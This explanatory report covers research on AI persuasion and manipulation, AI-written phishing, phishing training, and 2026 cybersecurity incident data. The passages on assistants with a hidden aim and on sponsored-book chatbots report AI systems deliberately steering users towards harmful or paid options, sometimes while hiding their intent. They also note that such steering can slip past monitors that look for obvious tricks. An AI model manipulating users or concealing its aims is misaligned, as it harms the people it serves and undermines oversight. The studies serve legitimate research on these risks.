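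On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving the models information about each participant made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The final stages of training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

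Telling models to supply facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some other techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

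As persuasiveness rose, accuracy tended to fall. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model optimised in every way they tested would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than a cause of persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

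Strong persuasion also does not require a leading company's model. The researchers trained a separate program to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. They then had a small, freely downloadable model write at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Rules that apply only to the largest models would not cover some persuasive ones.

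In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points further. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

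Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also change what people do. In the same project, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people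 in which AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, so a change in survey answers is a poor guide to what people will do.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that worked against their users. They gave 233 people invented situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping situations, one harmful option was a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

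One assistant tried to help, a second secretly tried to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. With either manipulative assistant, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases. The rate with the helpful assistant was 28% according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract, so the difference is at least 24 percentage points. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful one.

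The list of techniques made little difference. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used a manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the financial situations, 13% of those who used the assistant without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those who used the one with it. Nobody had asked them about this, so more may have had suspicions.

Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary shopper and lost nothing if they chose badly. A real buyer could look up the seller or ask a friend. The researchers also did not check whether the new preferences lasted.

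Google DeepMind ran a larger test with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim. The comparison group read cards with similarly one-sided information. This is a stricter comparison than no persuasion, because it helps separate the effect of the conversation from that of biased information.

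Some participants talked to a model told to use techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while others talked to a model with the same aim that was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two models usually changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often. On investments and policy, both generally had more effect than the cards. On health, the model told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, though this finding was exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues measured all these outcomes in the same session, so their results cannot show whether the effects lasted.

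Both studies suggest that an assistant's hidden aim matters more than its use of recognisable tricks. A monitor that searches conversations for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss an assistant that steers people just as well with calm, selective advice.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to take that side in their text as people who wrote without an assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

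*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants who saw slanted suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's view on a five-point scale, even if they did not accept the text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is an eighth of the scale's range, roughly comparable to the effect of a whole persuasive conversation in the political experiments.

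Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that reading ready-made arguments for the same view affected participants less than writing with biased AI suggestions, and that warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have helped to write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers with an AI assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and react to its suggestions instead. The experiments measured attitudes straight after the writing task, so the shift may fade, but people who use an assistant every day would keep seeing its suggestions.

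### Advertising inside the answer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. They also asked readers which books the system had favoured and scored the answers for accuracy, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias.

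| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search results listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

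The share of people who chose a sponsored book was nearly three times as high when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used search, although the search promotion had hardly any effect. The labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive but also harder to catch, a trade-off that an advertiser who fears a scandal might accept.

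Readers could then swap their book for $1. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most readers who had wanted their book before learning this still wanted it afterward. The study did not test whether the persuasion affected later purchases.

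The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average those books were no worse than the rest. In a real market, sponsored products might be worse, because sellers whose products attract few buyers on merit have more reason to pay for promotion. Similarly, operators of dubious websites were keen to buy the security seals that Edelman studied.

An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also found that most participants noticed the products the chatbot mentioned but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. Participants trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the advertising, and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. In the bookshop, however, the labels barely changed what people chose, so people may dislike a sponsored adviser and still take its advice.

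### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing is fraud by message, usually an email that imitates a trusted sender to trick the recipient into clicking a link or revealing a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Tailoring messages used to take skilled work, so criminals could target only a few people at a time.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails written by GPT-4 drew more clicks than generic phishing but far fewer than emails that people wrote using a method based on psychology. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported that automated emails did as well as those written by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a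 much larger test, run as part of a university's security training.

| Study | People | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Emails crafted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The percentages are the shares of recipients who clicked. The 2024 result does not establish that AI had caught up with experts, because each group had only about 25 people and the true rate behind each 54% could be from about 35% to 72%. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. The difference from the generic email is so large that it is unlikely to be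 due to chance.

In the university test, which is more realistic, the human writers still did much better. But the AI-written emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. If a person earned $20 an hour and needed 15 minutes to write an email, each email would cost $5 and each click about $21. A criminal can therefore get more clicks for the same money with the less convincing AI emails. AI could probably also do better than it did in this test, because the researchers used freely available models on their own computers and did little to optimise the attack.

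All these studies count clicks within a short campaign. They do not show how many people would then have entered a password, or how much money an attacker would have made.

### Whether training protects people

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this practice over eight months on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Four groups received different kinds of lesson after clicking, while a control group saw only an error page.

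Across the ten emails used, training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from about 14% to 12%. If an attacker emails 20 employees and each has an independent 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 95%. At 12%, it is still 92%. The hospital also required annual general security training, but employees who had just completed it did no better than those who had taken it long before.

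Whether people clicked depended much more on the email than on the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, more than half the staff (56%) clicked at least once.

Few employees learned much from the lessons. About 10% of recipients fell for a typical email, so most people received no lesson that month, and more than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial is strong evidence against this training as employers usually deliver it, but weaker evidence against teaching in general.

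Earlier studies of phishing training had mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which training helped people recognise phishing, though the benefit faded within months. Some workplace studies also reported improvement, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so staff may have learned something or the later emails may have been easier to spot. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees at another organisation, trained staff did slightly worse than untrained ones.

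Software may protect against phishing better than training does. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in an office. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university test, recommends that organisations also assume personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and limit the damage, which is the same approach CaMeL takes to language models.

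### Where influence becomes manipulation

Researchers must distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence before they can measure it. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. They draw on philosophers who disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

One view is that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the bookshop chatbot but not a guilt trip, which can be manipulative even when the victim sees what is happening. Robert Noggle instead argues that a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as an unjustified fear. That covers the guilt trip, but it requires a standard for how much guilt or fear a situation warrants. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they do not care whether their influence helps the other person see good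 reasons. On Klenk's view, a system that selects replies only by how much they will change someone's mind is manipulative even if every reply is true.

The political experiments show how hard it is to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The models gave reasons and evidence, as rational persuaders should, but many of their claims were false, and they made them faster than people could check. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes could in principle examine each one but in practice will not. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether a persuader must give people enough time to think or only the opportunity.

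Another test is whether people would reject the influence if they knew about it. The bookshop experiment comes close to applying this test. Most readers who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. But this doesn't show that they accepted the steering, because a reader can resent it and still want the book.

There is also no baseline free of influence. A search engine has to list something first, and even the helpful assistant in the trial by Sabour and colleagues sometimes left people preferring a harmful option. The practical question is often whose interests the influence serves, which a user usually cannot tell from the conversation alone.

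### Wei Dai's comparison with machine learning

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has suggested that human values may have weaknesses like those of machine-learning systems, which can fail on adversarial examples and in situations unlike those in their training. Dai sees no reason to expect people's judgements of what is good or right to be free of such problems. If they do have them, an AI system could lead someone to endorse something terrible by finding the right argument or experience, without breaking into anything.

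Dai suspects that people may judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations, and badly outside it. This is a stronger claim than that people make occasional errors of judgement, which few would dispute. If Dai is right, an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants may still be unsafe, because someone else can change what the user wants.

Other AI safety researchers have questioned the comparison. One replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition seems wrong, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, as happens in cults. This check may work well enough against other people but fail against a much more capable persuader.

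Another objection is that it is unclear what a person's values could be wrong about, whereas a classifier can be wrong about whether a photograph shows a cat. One answer is to compare those values with what the person would endorse after careful, undisturbed reflection. But nobody can observe that directly, and it might depend on the order in which the person meets the arguments.

The comparison has some empirical support for perception. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, cites research on human vision as evidence that people are not fully robust to adversarial examples either. The evidence on values is much thinner. In the experiments above, the closest thing to an optimised attack was the program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. It added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models and about 0.6 for the leading ones. People did not suddenly abandon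 their convictions, but choosing among a dozen replies is a weak form of search.

An attacker also cannot practise on a private copy of a person, as they can with a classifier, but they can practise on the public. The researchers trained their program on about 56,000 conversations, and a company with millions of users could collect far more. Such data would show what works on people in general, but not necessarily on a particular individual.

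### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point to how quickly the effects fade. AI persuasion had lost about 85% of its effect after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared within five months. A remaining shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale would rarely change which side someone is on. Rival political campaigns can also use the same models, so some of their effects may cancel out.

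The settings are artificial too. Participants were paid for their attention. Outside a study, many people would quit a 14-minute argument about public policy long before the end. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. The stakes were usually a small bonus, a free e-book or nothing. People are likely to take more care when their savings are at stake, and they can ask someone they trust for advice.

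People might also learn to discount advice from sources they distrust, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the other objections. Warnings did not protect users of the slanted writing assistant, the "Sponsored" labels had little effect, and earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But these studies tested only single encounters. Someone who discovers that an assistant has cheated them may stop using it, and the fear of losing customers could restrain its maker.

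These doubts are strongest for open political persuasion, where the AI system must first get someone's attention. They apply less to an assistant that people already consult about what to buy or how to reply to an email. An assistant that is present at each decision does not need to have a lasting effect. The doubts also apply little to phishing, since the university and hospital tests used people's ordinary inboxes and a fraudster may need only one click.

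## What records of attacks and losses show

If protection is not keeping up with people's reliance on computers, the effects should eventually appear in surveys and in the attack records of government agencies, insurers and security companies. The figures available in 2026 are mixed. Attackers start using newly published flaws within days, and organisations take longer than before to fix them. But Britain had fewer very serious incidents than in the previous year, and a smaller share of its businesses report breaches or attacks than two years earlier.

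### Britain's incident figures

The NCSC counts the attacks reported to it, the incidents in which it has to help the victim, and how many of those incidents it considers nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the figures for the year to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives those for the year to August 2026.

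| Year to 31 August | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%. The NCSC had counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, so the number more than doubled and then fell below 89. Jarnecki argued in 2025 that threats were outpacing defences, but the latest count does not continue that trend.

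The fall doesn't prove that Britain has become safer either. There may have been fewer serious attacks, or the NCSC may have changed which incidents it takes on and how it classifies them. Chance also matters, because one flaw in a widely used product can cause many incidents in one year and none in the next.

The number of reports is also a poor guide, because it depends partly on how many attacks organisations detect. The NCSC's free Early Warning service alerts organisations to signs of a break-in. Enrolment rose by 52% within a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, and the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. Better detection alone could therefore explain a 6% rise in reports.

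At large organisations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited an application open to the internet, sent a phishing message, misused a genuine account or exploited a remote access service. These categories include both unchanged factory-set passwords and previously unknown flaws, so the figure does not measure how easily victims could have stopped the attackers.

According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the uses of AI that the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Even intruders linked to foreign states often used vulnerabilities that the victim could already have patched.

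### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software frameworks in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Developers originally wrote these frameworks for red-teaming, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework. Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

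The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. But the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures and cost little. An exposed access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. Attacks that would not have earned enough to justify a week of skilled work can become profitable. ITPro cites CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. These figures count targets, not successful break-ins.

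Launching its annual review three weeks before its November warning, the NCSC said that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This is consistent with the later warning, because the attacks described in late November relied on familiar weaknesses rather than a surge in newly discovered ones.

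People also still carry out most of the attacks that the security company Rapid7 tracks. Rapid7 finds that attackers have adopted AI agents more slowly than the technology would allow. This finding is more credible because a company that sells protection has little to gain from playing down a new threat.

It is hard to estimate what share of attacks involve AI. The frameworks make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them, so attacks that use them may be overrepresented among those that defenders notice. A criminal who asks a chatbot to improve one email leaves no such trace. IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026) reports a figure of 32% for compromises in which generative AI helped attackers exploit a vulnerability. The figure comes from a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which received data from Anthropic on the misuse of Claude. Data on people who misuse an AI model cannot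 be used to estimate how many attackers work without one.

### The race to patch

A patch can help attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal where the flaw was. Customers then have to install the patch before someone attacks them. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a vulnerability's disclosure, according to Rapid7 data reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). For high-severity vulnerabilities, Rapid7 puts the average time to exploitation at three days.

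Organisations take much longer to respond. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon's annual study of data breaches examined how about 13,000 organisations dealt with these vulnerabilities. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and IT Brew.

| Vulnerabilities on CISA's list | Previous study | 2026 study |
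|---|---|---|
| Median number an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix one completely | 32 days | 43 days |

The credit-rating company Moody's found an even longer median, 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

The table suggests that workload matters more than neglect. A typical organisation seems to have fixed about four vulnerabilities both before its list grew by almost half (38% of 11) and after (26% of 16). This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a median with an overall share. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, says that telling organisations to patch faster no longer makes sense because they can't. Even the best performers fix only 30% to 40% of the cases in the first week.

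Verizon's data covers November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities, so AI did not cause this slowdown. The backlog was already growing when AI began to add to it.

The gap between three days and 43 days overstates the danger somewhat. Rapid7's figure covers only exploited vulnerabilities, and most published vulnerabilities are never exploited. An attacker who starts in the first week also does not reach every organisation that week. Fixing a flaw in a machine with no outside connection can often wait. Still, 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an exploited vulnerability. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that exploitation had overtaken stolen login details as the most common way in.

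Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that he blames technical debt, meaning old or badly maintained technology that its owners have put off repairing. He advises organisations to start with systems that face the internet and to automate updates where they can. The wave may have begun, since Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to Martin.

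Patching quickly has its own risk, since an update can disable the system it is meant to protect, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. The more updates an organisation installs, the more often it takes this risk. Testing every update first lowers the risk but gives attackers more time to exploit the unpatched system.

### A flaw that AI found for the defenders

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that could together let a stranger take over a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits the discovery to the model GPT-5.6 Sol. When PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data, it goes straight to its clean-up routine, which treats the half-built data as complete.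 An attacker who makes a request fail at the right moment can use the leftover data to run their own code.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The websites that depend on their work are worth far more than the foundation spends on it, as the theory of externalities would predict.

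The foundation planned to release a patch on 21 October. Four days earlier, someone tried to exploit the flaws against a honeypot, a decoy computer that Amazon runs to study attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). On 20 October some information leaked. French public bodies and the University of Vienna, among others, took their websites offline until they could install the patch. They gave up availability to protect integrity, and visitors lost access even to sites that no one had tried to attack.

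Attempts to exploit the flaws then rose into the millions, but early reports found few successes. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who attributes this partly to a protection that places a program's code and data at random positions in memory. Many of the circulating attack programs, some written with AI, did not work reliably on real servers. An attacker also has to know exactly which version of PHP a server runs. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the same pattern.

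Most websites could not simply install the official patch, because 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the foundation no longer supported. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that the foundation does not issue fixes for those versions. The NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws to British organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

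Finding and publishing a flaw can therefore leave some users worse off. In a simple model, publication lets attackers reach the share *u* of sites that stay unpatched. Without publication, they can reach every site, but only if they find the flaw themselves, which has probability *q*. Publishing then reduces the expected number of exposed sites when *q* is greater than *u*. If 73% of sites stayed unpatched, publishing would help only if attackers had more than a 73% chance of finding the flaw on their own. This model leaves out filters that block attacks on unpatched sites and unofficial patches from other suppliers. AI strengthens the case for searching first because, as flaws become easier for anyone to find, *q* approaches 1 and keeping them secret offers less protection.

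Governments have started to search their own systems in this way. A British pilot called Project DROMOS used leading AI models to look for weaknesses in government networks. Officials planned it for four weeks but extended it to systems in daily use, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The NCSC argues that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but that they must invest to realise it. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

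The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. Security could then improve on average but get worse for a small hospital or a family firm.

### Why the records can mislead

The records omit attacks that victims never notice and attacks that victims keep quiet about to protect their reputation. Anonymous surveys capture some of the second kind.

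Security companies publish many of the figures, and frightening numbers help them sell. They also see mainly their own customers, who may differ from everyone else. Their data still has some value. Verizon combines contributions from police forces, emergency response teams and other companies, and its finding on patching agrees in direction with that of Moody's. But the two medians, 43 and 87 days, differ by a factor of two, so neither should count as a precise measure of how slowly the world patches.

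Counts of attempts are especially easy to misread, because even a count in the millions is a poor guide to the number of attackers and no guide to the number of victims. After the PHP flaws became public, Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws. They came from roughly 3,200 internet addresses, an average of nearly 80 requests each. About a third of the traffic was labelled as defensive, for example as an authorised check for missing patches. Attackers can fake such labels, but many organisations were testing their own servers.

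Loss figures have a different problem, because a few events account for most of the damage. Suppose that 1,000 firms suffer a breach in one year. Of these, 990 lose £1,000 each, nine lose £100,000 each and one loses £50 million. The total is about £51.9 million, 96% of it lost by one firm, while the median loss is £1,000. If no firm suffers a huge loss the next year, the total falls to about £1.9 million even though the risk is the same. A single year's total therefore mostly reflects whether a rare disaster happened, and the median leaves such disasters out.

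SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business Study Finds Median Breach Costs Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019* (2026) describes an analysis of about 70,000 American insurance claims. Business interruption caused the largest losses. The rise in the median suggests that an ordinary breach at an insured firm has become more expensive, although general inflation explains part of the increase. The claims can't be used to measure how often breaches happen, because they exclude firms that had no insurance or never made a claim.

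Records are even weaker for individuals, who may be too embarrassed to report losing money to a fraudster. Organisations' records include some of the same deception, because attackers often target employees first. Verizon found that phishing by phone call and text message now generally succeeds more often than phishing by email, so the email experiments in hospitals and universities may understate what fraudsters can achieve.

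### More attacks and less risk

The number of attacks can rise while risk falls, if activity grows faster than attacks. Suppose a payment service handles 1 billion payments in one year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent, and 2 billion in a later year, of which 150,000 are fraudulent. The number of fraudulent payments has risen by half, but the risk per payment has fallen by a quarter, from 10 in 100,000 to 7.5 in 100,000.

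Whether customers are safer depends on why the number of payments grew. If twice as many people use the service, each of them faces a quarter less risk. If the same people make twice as many payments, each of them suffers 50% more fraud, even though each payment is safer. Reliance can outgrow protection in the same way, because a person who relies on networked systems for more things can face more total risk even while every system improves.

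The British government's breaches survey is one of the few sources that can show what share of businesses are attacked, because it samples all businesses and not only victims. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* (2026) reports that 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the previous year, about the same as a year earlier and down from 50% in 2023–24. Phishing affected 38%, compared with 42% two years before, and impersonation fell from 17% to 12%. The share reporting ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, fell from 3% to 1% within a year.

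This is some of the best evidence against the view that security is steadily getting worse. But the headline figure is limited because it counts both serious break-ins and phishing emails that employees recognised and deleted. Fewer firms were hit than two years earlier, but more reported serious harm than a year earlier. Reports of reputational damage rose from 1% to 3%, and reports of lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%. The fieldwork ended in December 2025, long before the increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described, so the next survey will be a better test of AI's effect.

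Protection has grown too. The number of certificates under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic precautions, rose by almost 20% in a year. Comparing that rise with the growth in AI use doesn't measure the gap between them, because a certificate shows that a firm took certain precautions, not how many attacks they stopped, and a count of firms that use AI doesn't show how much their AI systems can access.

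### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

The mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko has made the fullest case that this insecurity is tolerable. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he observed that a visitor from Mars would conclude that computer security was in crisis, but would have concluded the same ten, twenty and thirty years earlier. He saw a need to explain why none of the giant disasters that experts had predicted had happened, and why the world economy had prospered with the help of terribly insecure technology.

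His explanation starts from the idea that security exists to help people achieve other things. Society already lives with crime, storms and car accidents, and it only has to keep computer insecurity within similar bounds. He argued that people could not build completely secure systems and would not put up with them if they could, because they want more flexibility than formal rules allow. For example, an assistant might break a rule by signing for an absent manager to keep the office running.

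The physical and legal world around digital systems also limits what an attacker can gain. Odlyzko's favourite example is the signature on a fax. Anyone with scissors and a photocopier can forge one, yet businesses relied on them for decades because a single forged fax can seldom do much harm. The forger would also have to fake the phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that accompany it. Attackers also make mistakes, and a large crime usually needs more people, for example to launder the money, so there are more chances to be caught.

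On this account, computers are dangerous mainly because they make harmful actions easy, fast and widespread. The remedy is to slow some actions down and tie them to something physical. Electronic voting machines are insecure, but officials can check the result if each machine also prints a paper record. Odlyzko recommended that engineers "build dirty" by adding logs, cross-checks and deliberate clutter, so that an intruder cannot easily understand the system or leave without a trace.

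Odlyzko's 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity is not very important*, extended the argument. He expected improvised repairs to remain the basic method and to provide adequate security, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019). Organisations had gradually spent more on security as crime moved online, without rebuilding their systems from the ground up, and he saw this as a reasonable response to manageable threats.

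In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko said there would "surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'", meaning a devastating surprise attack on a country's computers. But solar storms, wars and programming errors can cause similar damage, and nobody can prevent them all. He argues that governments should therefore concentrate on recovering quickly from any of them, and businesses on ordinary crime. He recommends familiar measures such as two-factor login and backups that are hard to corrupt. He adds that the system that restores the backups is small enough for engineers to prove correct, unlike a giant operating system.

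When he was asked why such ordinary advice was controversial, he replied that these measures would have prevented most of the damaging attacks so far. Organisations had known about them for decades and often did not bother to use them. He concluded that security had not been very important to them.

### Testing the argument against 2026

Much of what happened in 2026 fits Odlyzko's account. The NCSC says good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent AI-assisted attacks, which is close to what he said in the interview. The first weeks of attacks on PHP also show the value of clutter, because random memory layouts and a confusing variety of versions hindered attackers. His advice on recovery also has some support. In Verizon's study, ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but 69% of the victims did not pay. Some may have refused because they had backups,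 and others because they distrusted the criminals.

An attack that ordinary precautions could have prevented may still be hard to prevent in practice. Suppose a firm needs 20 precautions, and each is in place and working 98% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 will be working at once only about 67% of the time. An attacker who checks continually will find a gap, and an investigator will later say, correctly, that a simple measure would have closed it. Verizon's figures suggest that many organisations can no longer keep up with patching, one of these ordinary precautions.

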